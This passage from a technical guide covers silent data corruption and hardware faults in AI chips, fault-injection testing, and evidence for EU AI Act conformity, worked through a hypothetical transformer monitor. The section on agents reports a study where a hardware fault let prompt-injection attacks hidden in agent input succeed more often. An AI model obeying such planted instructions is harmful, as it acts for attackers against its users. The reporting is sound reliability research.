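In its risk table, the firm relied partly on *error-correcting memory*, which stores a few extra bits with each piece of data. The usual kind can correct one flipped bit but only detect two. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out that this memory can fail when three or more bits flip, and that it doesn't catch errors that arise during a calculation or on unprotected connections. The monitor's network could therefore read a correct weight from memory and still multiply it wrongly.

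*Silent data corruption* is a wrong result that no check catches. For the monitor, it is worse than a crash, because a simple timer can detect a stalled chip, restart it and alert the control centre. If the chip silently corrupts a calculation, the monitor may miss a dangerous fault or black out a town, and nobody will know why.

Engineers express failure rates in *FIT* (failures in time), the number of failures expected in one billion hours of operation. If the monitor's chip has a rate of 100 FIT, one chip would run for about 1,140 years on average between failures. But 1,000 monitors running for 20 years add up to 175 million hours, so the firm should expect 17 or 18 failures. A FIT figure means little without a definition of failure, because one supplier may count every flipped bit, most of which do no harm, while another counts only the faults that stop the chip.

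### What one flipped bit can do

AI chips usually store numbers in a floating-point format, which resembles scientific notation. The 32-bit version has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. It stores 0.2 as roughly 1.6 × 2⁻³. The effect of flipping a single bit of that number depends on which bit it is:

| Flipped bit | Result |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.19999999 |
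| Highest fraction bit | 0.1375 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.4 |
| Highest exponent bit | 6.8 × 10³⁷ |
| Sign bit | −0.2 |

The change in the lowest fraction bit would almost certainly have no noticeable effect on a neural network, but the change in the highest exponent bit can overwhelm every other number in the calculation. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this same jump, from about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷, in a fault injection test on a language model. The huge value spread through the later steps, and the model gave a wrong output without any warning.

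The effect of flipping a bit also depends on the original value. The highest exponent bit is 0 for numbers smaller than 2, so flipping it makes them enormous. In the number 4 that bit is 1, and flipping it gives a value so close to zero that the network's output may barely change.

### The methods and their blind spots

| Method | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Field records | Years of operation with many chips | Errors that nobody noticed |
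| Radiation beam | Time at a special facility, with the real chip | Ageing and manufacturing defects |
| Gate-level simulation | Up to millions of computer hours, plus access to the chip's design | Effects on a complete AI system |
| Instruction-level injection | Hundreds or thousands of GPU hours | Faults in circuits that the program's instructions can't reach |
| Software injection | Minutes to weeks on an ordinary GPU | How the hardware hides or spreads a fault |

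Field records show the faults that occur in actual use. But silent corruption leaves no error message, so an operator finds it only by investigating a strange result or repeating a calculation. A firm with only 50 monitors in service would also wait a very long time for useful fault data.

A radiation beam produces errors in a chip much faster than natural radiation does. At the ChipIr facility in the UK, the neutron flux is about a billion times the natural level, so an hour in the beam is equivalent to roughly a billion hours of natural exposure. The number of errors per hour is therefore a rough estimate of the chip's FIT rate (failures per billion hours) for neutrons. Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages*, describe tests at ChipIr on three GPUs running image classifiers. They calculate that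 one hour of beam time for each of the 50,000 images in a standard test set would take about 5.7 years, so researchers can use only a small selection. Even a long test of a complex device may produce no errors.

Simulation works on a model of the circuit. Gate-level simulation follows individual logic gates. *Register-transfer level* simulation is somewhat coarser and follows data between registers, the small stores where a chip keeps the numbers it is working on. Both are slow. In *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026), simulating a complete small chip took an hour and 16 minutes for just the first layer of an image classifier. Simulating only the chip's matrix multiplier took under six seconds. The paper's tool runs most of the network as ordinary software and simulates the hardware only for the piece of the calculation with the fault. This is on average only 6% slower than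 injecting faults in software alone.

*Instruction-level injection* runs the real program on a real GPU and flips a bit in a register as an instruction uses it. Chai and colleagues tested six language models this way. A single flip led to a crash or a wrong output in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. Of the 200 silent corruptions they examined, 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong memory addresses, as when the GPU wrote a correct result in the wrong place. Injectors that only change a network's weights would miss the address errors and most of the crashes.

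*Software injection* directly changes the network's weights or the intermediate values it calculates (its *activations*). It takes little computation and needs no knowledge of the chip, so a firm can use it before choosing one. But its results can differ greatly from what the hardware would do. Tonetto and colleagues compared software injection with hardware simulation on ten image classifiers. Software injection gave an estimate of 2.98% for the share of faults that change the answer, while hardware simulation gave 0.55%. The ratio between the two estimates ranged from less than two for one classifier to about eleven for another, so a firm can't correct its software result by dividing it by a fixed number.

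Software injection overestimated the effect of faults here because it corrupts a value the network is about to use. In a chip, the flipped bit may be in a register whose contents no longer matter, or the next step may multiply the wrong number by zero. Software injection can also underestimate the effect, because one flipped control bit in the matrix multiplier can corrupt a whole column of results, and an injector that changes one number at a time never reproduces that.

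More detailed methods can also give different results. Ahmadilivani and colleagues examined versions of the same small matrix unit using four methods. The share of faults that corrupted its output was 5% in hardware emulation, 33% in a high-level model, 64% in logic simulation and 87% in a structural simulation. The versions differed in size and in which parts could receive a fault, which explains at least some of the gap. An inspector who reads that a chip is "5% vulnerable" should ask how the provider measured that figure.

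### Planning an injection campaign

A fault injection campaign consists of many runs with one deliberate fault in each. For the monitor, the firm would take these steps:

1. Choose the *fault model*, which describes how the fault appears. A flipped bit can represent a particle strike, and a bit stuck at 1 can represent wear.
2. List the *sites*, meaning every place and moment at which the fault could occur, such as each bit of each weight.
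3. Draw a random sample of sites, because there are usually too many to test them all.
4. Select the workload, here the sensor recordings that the network will classify during the test.
5. Define the outcome classes before the first run.
6. Run each recording without a fault, repeat it with one, and compare the results.

The comparison works only if the system always gives the same output for the same input. Otherwise, it cannot separate the effect of a hardware fault from ordinary variation. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, made their models always pick the most likely next word.

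The choice of test inputs can change the result as much as the choice of method. In the beam tests and in software, Ahmadilivani and colleagues compared images that the classifier recognised with high confidence with images it had barely got right. The failure rates differed by up to a factor of ten, because a small error can change a close decision. If the monitor's maker tested only severe, obvious transformer faults, the monitor would look very resistant to chip faults. The maker should also test weak faults and harmless disturbances that score close to the trip setting.

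Researchers normally sort the outcomes into *masked* faults, which leave the output unchanged, *detected* errors, crashes or hangs, and silent corruption. But they define silent corruption differently. Chai and colleagues count any change in a language model's output, even one different word, whereas Tonetto and colleagues count a fault as critical only if it changes the classifier's first choice. The monitor needs classes that match its risk table:

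| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Masked | Same score, same decision |
| Harmless change | Different score, same decision |
| Silent miss | The monitor leaves a faulty transformer connected |
| Silent false trip | The monitor disconnects a healthy transformer |
| Detected error | The monitor reports a problem |
| Crash or hang | The monitor stops until it restarts |

A single "failure rate" would hide the difference between a silent miss, which may end in a fire, and a crash that a timer repairs within a second. The firm should also record how long each restart takes, since a real transformer fault could occur during the restart.

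### How many faults to inject

The earlier calculation of test cases asked whether a miss rate was below a limit. An injection campaign usually estimates a rate instead, which calls for a different formula. Suppose there are *N* possible faults and a fraction *p* of them would change the monitor's decision. If the firm picks *n* of them at random, without repeats, the standard error of the measured fraction is

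√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1) ).

The second factor corrects for testing a large share of all the faults, and it reaches zero when the firm tests every one. The firm wants the margin of error *e* to equal *t* standard errors, where *t* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Setting *e* equal to *t* times the expression above, squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives

*n* = *N* / (1 + *e*²(*N* − 1)/(*t*²*p*(1 − *p*))).

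The firm doesn't know *p* before the test, so it uses 0.5, the value that requires the largest sample. With a very large *N*, the formula then approaches

*n* = *t*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*e*² = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 9,604

for a margin of one percentage point. With only 100,000 possible faults, the firm would need 8,763. At 99% confidence and a very large *N*, it would need about 16,600. The size of the network hardly matters once *N* is in the millions, which is why campaigns on very large models are possible at all.

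This margin can be too wide for rare failures. Suppose 0.34% of faults change the decision, the rate Tonetto and colleagues measured in hardware simulation for one classifier. The firm would see about 33 such cases in 9,604 injections, with a 95% interval of about 0.12 percentage points either side. That is narrower than the one point it planned for, but the estimate could still be off by about a third. As in the accuracy tests, the calculation accounts only for chance, so a larger sample can't make up for an unrealistic fault model.

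A firm needs many more injections if it wants a separate estimate for each part of the network. Running 9,604 injections for each of 32 bit positions in each of ten layers would take about three million in total. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number by exploiting the fact that the same flip affects different values differently. The method records which values occur in each layer, then sorts them into ranges within which flipping a given bit has a similar numerical effect. It assigns more injections to ranges that are common or whose outcome is hard to predict, and fewer to the rest.

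Finally, it weights each range's failure rate by how often values in that range occur. Suppose 90% of a layer's values lie in a range where flipping the bit never changes the answer, and the other 10% lie in a range where flipping it changes the answer 20% of the time. The failure rate for that layer and bit is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%.

Bires and colleagues' method needed up to 72.1 times fewer injections than an established method (about 24,000 instead of 1.75 million) to reach a margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence. On average, it needed 44.9 times fewer for faults in activations and 11.2 times fewer for faults in weights. They checked the result on one small classifier by injecting all 9.4 million possible faults. The new method's estimates stayed within the margin, and it needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, while the established method took more than seven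 hours.

With savings like these, even a small firm can run a serious software fault-injection campaign. But the method has been tried only with single flipped bits in 32-bit numbers, and Bires and colleagues say they did not set out to test whether that fault model is realistic.

### When single-bit flips are the minority

In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in a data-centre GPU at gate level, using more than three million computer hours. The team, most of whom work at the GPU maker NVIDIA, held one point in the circuit at a time at 0 or 1 and ran 63 small programs, mostly additions and multiplications of the kind that neural networks use. They recorded about 25,000 cases of silent corruption, with 600 million wrong values in total.

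| Kind of wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Set to zero | 50.68% |
| Wrong but valid number | 48.31% |
| Infinity or "not a number" | 1.01% |

Single-bit flips never made up more than 40% of the wrong but valid numbers, or less than a fifth of all wrong values. Tung and colleagues contrast this with reports on ordinary processors (CPUs), where 72–98% of the corrupted values had one flipped bit.

The wrong values also formed patterns. A fault in the control circuits often corrupted 20–75% of the output of one GPU processing block, and errors tended to recur at regular intervals in memory, such as every eighth or sixteenth value. A number's fraction bits flipped more often than its exponent bits.

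A campaign that flips one random bit at a time therefore overstates the damage from these faults in one way and understates it in another. It hits the exponent too often, since eight of the 32 bits in a number belong to it, and so exaggerates the damage to a single value. But it corrupts only one value, when a real defect might corrupt thousands. Nobody can tell in advance which effect will be larger for a given network, so the firm can't assume that a single-bit campaign overestimates the total damage.

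More bit flips generally cause more harm. In the matrix unit that Ahmadilivani and colleagues emulated, the share of corrupted outputs rose from about 5% with one flip to 10.5% with two and 22.8% with six. Huang and colleagues found a smaller effect in a language model, whose average accuracy over 13 tasks was 64.0% with one flip and 61.9% with two in the same weight.

Single-bit campaigns are still useful. Tung and colleagues studied only permanent faults, and a single flip remains a reasonable first model of a particle striking a memory cell. These campaigns also let a firm compare two versions of its network under the same conditions. However, it would be a mistake to present their results as the effect of hardware faults in general.

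Tung and colleagues suggest that software injectors imitate the patterns they measured for wear and manufacturing defects. The injector divides a layer's output into blocks and, within them, sets values to zero or flips several bits, with probabilities that depend on which part of the chip is faulty. The monitor's maker could run this as a second campaign and report the two results separately. It should examine the zeros closely, because a network whose last layer outputs zero might well report "normal operation" during a real transformer fault. The common check for infinities and invalid numbers would catch only about 1% of these wrong values.

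The exact percentages are a weaker guide because the simulated programs started with their output memory set to zero. Tung and colleagues think many of the zeros were places where the faulty GPU never wrote a result. In a product that reuses its memory, those places could hold old values instead. For the monitor, an old value might be "all normal" from a second earlier, which is no better than a zero. Only the manufacturer of the monitor's chip could run the same simulation for that chip.

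### Faults while a language model answers

If the applicant-ranking program used a language model, its provider would also have to consider such faults. Huang and colleagues flipped one bit per run in three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by up to about four percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and five on mathematics and coding. These averages combine many harmless faults with a few that ruin the answer.

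The effect of a fault depends heavily on when it occurs. A language model first processes the whole prompt and then produces its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Microsoft's Phi model scored 84.0% without faults and 79.4% when a calculation went wrong during the first token. Faults during later tokens made no difference because the first token already contained the answer. A program that outputs only a score for each applicant would be vulnerable in the same way.

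The effect also depended on which bit was flipped. In the 16-bit format the researchers used, flipping the highest exponent bit reduced Phi's accuracy on the same questions to 62.8%, while flipping any other bit left it above 80%. The last three or four layers were the most sensitive, since the network has little chance to dampen an error that late.

Some of these findings suggest that protection against hardware faults can add little delay. Huang and colleagues had the model produce the first token twice and restart if the two tokens differed. This caught 82% of the harmful faults and delayed the first token by 3.4%. The check can miss faults that damage the stored prompt, because both attempts then use the same corrupted data.

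### Faults in agents

An AI agent uses a language model repeatedly to choose actions, carry them out with software tools and react to the results. It might notice a mistake and correct it, or act on the mistake and make things worse. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) compared about 2,400 normal runs with more than 4,300 runs that had two random bits flipped in one of the model's weights. The study used two flips because standard error-correcting memory can't repair them.

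Agents recovered from some errors. When a fault caused the main model to call a tool incorrectly, the model still completed the task in 24.4% of cases, usually after detecting that the action had not worked. Another model did so in only 3.3% of cases. No agent recovered when the model got stuck repeating a single token until it reached its output limit. Across all three sets of tasks, faults increased the main model's average output by 38%, almost entirely because of these repetitions.

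A provider can easily detect endless repetition, but a fluent answer with a wrong number in it is harder to catch. Rubey and colleagues found both kinds of error, and the wrong but fluent answers included an unjustified change to a payment. On smart-home tasks, hardware faults reduced the share of fully correct results from 75.6% to 71.4%.

The researchers also tested security with a set of tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data that the agent reads. On average, faults barely changed how often the attacks succeeded. The researchers then picked one fault that had let an attack through and tested it on all the tasks. The attack success rate rose from 31% to 43%, although the agent did its ordinary work as well as before. A normal accuracy check can therefore miss a fault that makes an agent easier to manipulate. This result does not show how common such faults are, because the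 researchers chose the fault for its bad effect.

### Faults during training

A hardware fault during training can damage the finished model, and the provider then copies the damage into every product it sells. The provider does have a chance to notice, because it tests the model for accuracy before release. A fault that occurs in one monitor's chip three years after installation affects only that monitor, but no release test can find it.

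Tyagi and colleagues studied permanent faults in training, with a team that overlaps with the one behind the gate-level study. They simulated defects in NVIDIA's H100 GPU, recorded more than 6,000 error patterns and replayed them while training two small language models from scratch, 7,664 times in all. Between 57% and 76% of the runs ended with a model about as good as one trained without faults, judged by how well it predicted text. For the smaller model, the outcome depended strongly on the number format:

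| Format | About as good | Noticeably changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (16 bits, larger exponent) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

The formats with more crashes had fewer silently damaged models. A provider might well prefer them, since it can restart a crashed run but may never notice a damaged model. Huang and colleagues, who measured accuracy in use, ranked BF16 as the most vulnerable format they tested and FP16 as more robust. A provider should therefore check which kind of failure a study counted before relying on it alone to choose a number format.

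The percentages also depend on how often the simulated defect was active. When it affected no more than 1% of training steps, the final models were practically as good as normal ones, and clear damage began at 5%. Tyagi and colleagues chose these rates to cover a wide range, so the table does not estimate the odds for a real training run. They also gave single-bit flips more weight than multi-bit patterns, which does not match the gate-level simulation results well.

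Some of the larger models that had recovered from a fault, or never appeared to suffer from it, predicted text well but did worse on reading and reasoning tests. This is a reason to test a finished model on its actual task rather than rely on its training records.

Altenbernd and colleagues tested intermittent faults during the training of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. When they varied which bit was flipped, only flips in the exponent measurably affected the result. In a later test with some of the most harmful settings, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps on average. They then added a check for unusually large changes to the model and repeated the last step whenever it was triggered. This removed almost all the damage and slowed training by about 1%. However, they switched the faults off during the repeated step, and a real defect might recur.

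### What large operators have reported

The best-known field figures on silent data corruption come from training. According to Tyagi and colleagues, Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3, which Meta described in 2024. Google estimated in its 2023 report on Gemini that such corruption occurred every week or two.

Meta's six events correspond to roughly 290 FIT per GPU, if all 16,000 GPUs ran for the whole 54 days (about 20.7 million GPU-hours). With so few events, the 95% interval runs from about 110 to 630. The true rate of corruption is probably higher, because Meta could count only the cases that interrupted the work and that it traced to this cause. Google's estimate can't be converted to FIT without the number of chips.

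There seem to be no comparable public figures for *inference*, the everyday use of a finished model. The training figures are a poor substitute because training keeps thousands of chips under heavy load for weeks, and one bad result can stop the whole job, so engineers investigate. During inference, a user may not notice a wrong answer, or may blame the model rather than the hardware.

For the monitor, 290 FIT would be little more than a guess, because its chip is smaller, runs a lighter workload and sits in a substation instead of a cooled data centre. The firm should ask the manufacturer for failure data on the exact chip, and ask which faults it counted and at what temperature. The firm can also collect its own data by having each monitor regularly classify a stored recording with a known result. Wrong answers would reveal some of the permanent faults that otherwise go unnoticed, and the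 firm would gradually build the field record it lacks.

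## Using hardware reliability evidence in a conformity assessment

Fault injection tests, supplier data and field records can show how often the transformer monitor's chip malfunctions and what happens when it does. The firm still has to decide whether the AI Act requires this evidence and where it belongs in the assessment. The Act sets no failure rate for hardware and doesn't mention fault injection, so the answer depends on how one reads a few general phrases.

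### Whether the Act requires it

Article 15(4) of the AI Act comes closest to requiring hardware reliability evidence. In the European Commission's copy, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies that may occur within the system" or in its environment. On an ordinary reading, this includes a chip multiplying two numbers incorrectly. The paragraph also says robustness can be achieved through redundancy, backups and fail-safe plans, which engineers have long used to protect against equipment failure. Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Recital 75*, which explains the requirement, gives the example of a system that can safely interrupt its own operation when an anomaly occurs.

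The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what the instructions for use must contain. Point 3(e) covers the system's hardware requirements, expected lifetime, and necessary maintenance, including how often to carry it out. A provider can't estimate that lifetime reliably without knowing how the chip ages. Under point 3(b)(ii), the instructions must also state the level of robustness that the provider tested and that customers can expect, along with foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. For example, a grid company that keeps the monitor in an unventilated cabinet needs to know if its chip makes more errors above 60 °C.

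The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to describe the hardware on which the system is meant to run. The definition of a safety component also suggests, less directly, that the assessment should cover hardware. The monitor is high-risk partly because its "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger people, so it would be odd for the assessment to ignore hardware faults, one of the main causes of malfunction.

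There are good arguments against reading the Act as requiring evidence of hardware reliability. The definition of a safety component determines which systems the Act covers but creates no duty to test anything. "Hardware resources" may only mean enough memory and speed, and a provider can describe a chip without knowing its failure rate. Article 15(4) singles out faults that arise from interaction with people or other systems, which suggests that its drafters were thinking more of unexpected inputs than of defective memory. But it introduces those faults with the words "in particular", so it does not exclude other kinds.

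The most recent argument against using hardware reliability evidence is Recital 37 of the Omnibus, where the European Union describes the high-risk requirements as addressing risks specific to AI and complementing the product laws in Annex I "without duplicating them". Hardware faults such as bit flips can corrupt a spreadsheet as easily as a neural network, so one could conclude that they are a matter for product law.

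This argument is weak for the monitor. The recital concerns overlap with the laws in Annex I, none of which covers the transformer, so there is nothing to duplicate. The recital also lists poor robustness as an AI-specific risk, and the Omnibus did not change Article 15. The same flipped bit can be harmless in one model and change the decision in another, and ordinary tests of the chip would not reveal this difference.

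The recital matters more for the software that marks tumours. If medical device law already requires evidence about the equipment, the manufacturer should be able to use that evidence for the AI Act too. The Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the duties under the two laws.

The Act therefore probably requires the provider to deal with hardware faults but lets it choose the evidence. The monitor's maker has less choice because it listed chip failure as a risk that could kill someone and scored it as not acceptable until evidence supports a lower score. Under Article 9(5), the firm can't finish its assessment without that evidence, whichever reading of Article 15(4) is right.

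At least one group of practitioners already reads the Act this way. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, the checklist for recruitment tools, came out of work between Italian researchers and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Its questions under Article 15(4) cover which classes of failure the provider has tested, such as hardware faults, and how the system detects them in use. They also cover the acceptable mean times to failure and to repair, and who is accountable for them. The checklist has no legal force and suggests no values for these times. But if a checklist for hiring software includes such questions, the maker of a device that can black out a town should expect them too.

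### Redundancy and safe failure

Under Article 15(4), redundancy "may" achieve robustness, so providers can use other means, and the recruitment checklist marks the passage as not legally binding. In the redundancy chapter of its robustness guide, AESIA tells providers to supply automatic copies of models, data and logs, mechanisms that let each component fail safely, recovery tools, and a way to trace changes in the data. Providers should keep the copies both locally and elsewhere, ideally on a second device or with a secure cloud host.

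AESIA's example is software that helps police identify false crime reports. Citizens can file a report at any station at any time, so the provider runs the system in several data centres with duplicate storage and servers. If one site fails, another takes over.

A backup data centre protects the police against an outage but not against silent data corruption. Each report still goes through one server, and if that server calculates wrongly, the system does not switch to the backup because it has detected no failure. To catch the error, two computers must process the same report and compare their results. A provider that cites its backup data centre as evidence of resilience to faults has addressed outages but not silent data corruption, and Article 15(4) seems to cover both.

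The monitor's maker could fit two chips that run the same network on the same readings. If their outputs differ, one chip is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. A third chip would allow a majority vote to identify the faulty one, but would raise the monitor's price. The extra chips would not correct the network's own mistakes, because all three would run the same network and miss the same transformer fault.

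The firm also has to define what failing safely means for its product. AESIA recommends that a system whose robustness is compromised alert the people responsible and shut down if nobody responds within a safe time. For the monitor, shutting down could mean opening the breakers, in which case every chip error would cut off the town. It could also mean leaving the transformer connected and relying on the relays until a technician arrives.

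The figures from the risk assessment show that the second option is much safer. If a transformer develops a dangerous fault once in 50 years, the chance of one on any given day is about 1 in 18,000. The relays miss one fault in ten, so if the monitor is out of service for a day, the chance of a dangerous fault going undetected that day is about 1 in 180,000. When the monitor detects its own failure, it should therefore take no action except to raise an alarm in the control centre.

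### What the functional safety standards offer

Engineers have assessed this kind of risk for decades as *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly, such as a relay opening when it should. The basic standard is IEC 61508. According to *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023), it applies to every industry, covers hardware and software throughout a system's life, and treats failure as a matter of probability.

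IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SIL), each with a range of permitted failure. The range depends on how often the equipment has to act:

| Level | Acts at most once a year: probability of failing when needed | Acts more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
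| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The monitor belongs in the first column for missed faults, since it has to act about once in 50 years. The firm can't claim SIL 1 on the basis of its limit of one miss in 20, even though the figure falls in that range, because the ranges apply to random hardware failures. A neural network that misses a certain kind of arc will miss it every time, which is a design error. IEC 61508 deals with design errors through prescribed methods of development and review. Those methods depend on a written specification of what the software should do, whereas a trained network has learned this from examples.

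ISO 26262 adapts the approach to road vehicles, with levels from ASIL A to ASIL D. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) gives targets of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour (10 FIT) for ASIL D and 10⁻⁷ (100 FIT) for ASIL C. Its table also lists 10⁻⁶ for ASIL B and 10⁻⁵ for ASIL A, but the standard recommends 10⁻⁷ for B and sets no target for A. All these targets apply only to failures that violate a safety goal, so a chip with 500 FIT of raw errors can meet a 10 FIT target if the system masks or catches enough of them.

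Ranjbar and colleagues also argue that protecting a system at only one level, such as the chip, takes too much power, space and time for most small devices. They recommend spreading the protection across hardware, system software and the application. In the monitor, error-correcting memory could handle most bit flips, the system software could check the stored weights, and a simple rule in the application could reject outputs that make no physical sense.

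The main document for AI itself is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards published in an identical national edition as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report treats reliable hardware as no less important for AI than for other software, and describes how a hardware fault can disturb the order of a program's steps, the incoming sensor data or the output. It cites parts of IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 for lists of fault models.

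The technical report also supports fault injection. It suggests changing individual weights to simulate hardware faults and measuring what fraction of failures leads to safe behaviour. But its claim that deep neural networks have low vulnerability to *soft errors* (transient faults) is too general to rely on, given how often single bit flips disrupted the language models that Chai and colleagues tested.

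On design, the technical report prefers a system that can tolerate a failure to one that merely has a better model. It describes three arrangements, any of which can be enough:

- A conventional backup takes over when a detector finds the AI's behaviour unsafe.
- A supervisor keeps the AI's output within limits known to be safe.
- Several AI components run side by side and vote.

The relays already give the monitor something close to the first arrangement, but they miss the faults the monitor is meant to catch. A supervisor could block a disconnection when current, temperature and pressure are all normal, which would prevent many false trips but few silent misses.

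ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, the TS 22440 series. According to the certification company Nemko, the series builds on the 2024 document, which gives guidance but sets no requirements. Part 1 will contain requirements, and work on it began in May 2024, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *ISO/IEC AWI TS 22440-1*. The committee's comment period on Part 3, which gives examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026, according to *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* from ISS, the Serbian standards institute. BSI, the British standards body, lists the same scope as before, which includes both AI inside safety functions and the use of conventional safety functions to guard an AI system.

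The new series may not settle the hardest problem, which is how to verify machine-learning components for safety-critical use. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) treats this as an open question. Hardware faults are easier to deal with because engineers have failure rates and established methods for them.

### Why following these standards gives no presumption

Full compliance with IEC 61508 does not give a firm a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. Under Article 40, the presumption comes only from harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal for the Act's requirements. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 are international standards with no such citation, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 contains no requirements that a product could meet. A functional safety standard cited under another law, such as the one on machinery, gives a presumption of conformity with that law only.

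The Omnibus could change this for some products. Article 40(2) now requires the Commission to request standards or similar documents that help companies comply with both the AI Act and an Annex I law. According to a recital, these should build on the harmonised standards under both laws, which could bring established safety methods into AI assessments. This would make little difference for the monitor, because it falls under no Annex I law.

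The standards are still worth using. Article 8 requires providers to take account of the state of the art, and an inspector will more easily accept a method that engineers have used for decades than one the firm invented. Annex IV also calls for a provider with no harmonised standards to list the other standards it applied. The firm should write that it used IEC 61508's method for random hardware failures, not that the monitor "complies with IEC 61508", because that would be a claim about the whole product, including the neural network.

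### A failure-rate calculation for the monitor

The following figures are invented. Suppose the monitor's stored weights suffer 500 FIT of corruption that the error-correcting memory neither repairs nor reports. Suppose also that 4% of these corruptions make the monitor miss dangerous faults. A monitor then enters this hidden state at a rate of

500 × 10⁻⁹ × 0.04 = 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

It stays there until a clean copy replaces the weights. If this happens once a year, or every 8,760 hours, the probability of being in the hidden state is zero just after a reload and about 1.75 × 10⁻⁴ just before the next. The average is half of that:

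2 × 10⁻⁸ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 8.8 × 10⁻⁵.

Engineers use the same approximation for any hidden failure that a periodic test or repair removes. Since a transformer fault can occur at any point in the year, the average is the chance that corrupted weights will make the monitor miss it.

Suppose the network misses 0.1% of dangerous faults even when its weights are intact. Hardware then adds less than a tenth of that, and the firm would do better to spend its money on the network. With a worse chip, the picture reverses:

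| Uncorrected corruption | Weights reloaded | Average chance of the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| 500 FIT | Yearly | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 500 FIT | Daily | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 50,000 FIT | Yearly | 8.8 × 10⁻³ |
| 50,000 FIT | Daily | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

At 50,000 FIT, with the weights reloaded yearly, hardware causes almost nine times as many misses as the network does. Improving the network would therefore barely reduce the total, but reloading the weights daily would make the misses caused by hardware negligible again.

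The firm may only be able to support its weaker claim, that the network misses no more than one in 20 of the faults that the relays miss. If the network is at that limit, the worse chip with yearly reloading raises the total share missed from 5% to about 5.8%, and the monitor no longer meets its own criterion. The accuracy test should therefore leave a margin for hardware errors. In the earlier estimate for 1,000 monitors over 20 years, the network's misses led to 0.2 accidents with injuries, and the worse chip would add about 0.035.

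The calculation rests on several assumptions, and the firm should record them with the result:

- The corruption rate is constant. In reality, an ageing chip may make more errors, so the oldest monitors could be the worst.
- In the hidden state, the monitor misses every dangerous fault. If it misses only some of them, the figures are too high.
- Reloading restores the weights completely from an intact copy. It doesn't repair a memory cell that is stuck at 1, which will corrupt the new weights in the same place.
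- Chip errors and transformer faults are independent. A heatwave can cause both.
- The 4% comes from a realistic injection campaign.
- Only stored weights go wrong. Errors in the chip's arithmetic, its control circuits or the monitor's program need estimates of their own.

The 4% has less statistical uncertainty than the failure rate. With 9,604 injections, its 95% interval would run from about 3.6% to 4.4%, whereas the failure rates of the two chips in the table differ by a factor of 100. The fault model is a larger weakness of the 4% figure, because software injection can greatly overestimate the share of harmful faults, as it did in the comparison by Tonetto and colleagues.

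### Reloading, checking and counting

The table makes frequent reloading look free, but a monitor may be blind while it loads. If a reload takes 30 seconds and happens daily, the monitor is out of action for 0.035% of the time. That is about 14 times the remaining risk from corruption on the worse chip. For a rate λ into the hidden state, an interval *T* and a pause *d*, the total chance of being unable to respond is roughly

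λ*T*/2 + *d*/*T*,

which is smallest when *T* = √(2*d*/λ). On the worse chip, λ is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and a 30-second pause gives an interval of about 91 hours, or nearly four days. The total is then 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, half of what daily reloading would give. The firm can avoid the trade-off by loading the new weights into spare memory and switching over only when they are ready.

If the firm has no failure rate for its chip, it can instead calculate the highest rate it could accept. Suppose it allows hardware to add a tenth of the network's 0.1%, or 10⁻⁴. With yearly reloading, the chip must stay below about 570 FIT of uncorrected corruption, which the firm would struggle to prove. With daily reloading and no pause, the limit rises to about 208,000 FIT. For this kind of fault only, a small software change can thus replace evidence that would take years to collect.

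It is better still to compare the old weights with the clean copy before overwriting them. Each difference is a corruption that would otherwise go unnoticed, so this check lets every monitor provide field data. If 50 monitors ran for a year and found no difference, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the corruption rate of 3 in 438,000 hours, or about 6,850 FIT. This would rule out the worse chip in the table. To confirm 500 FIT, the firm would need about 685 years of monitor operation without a corruption, which 1,000 monitors would accumulate in just over eight months.

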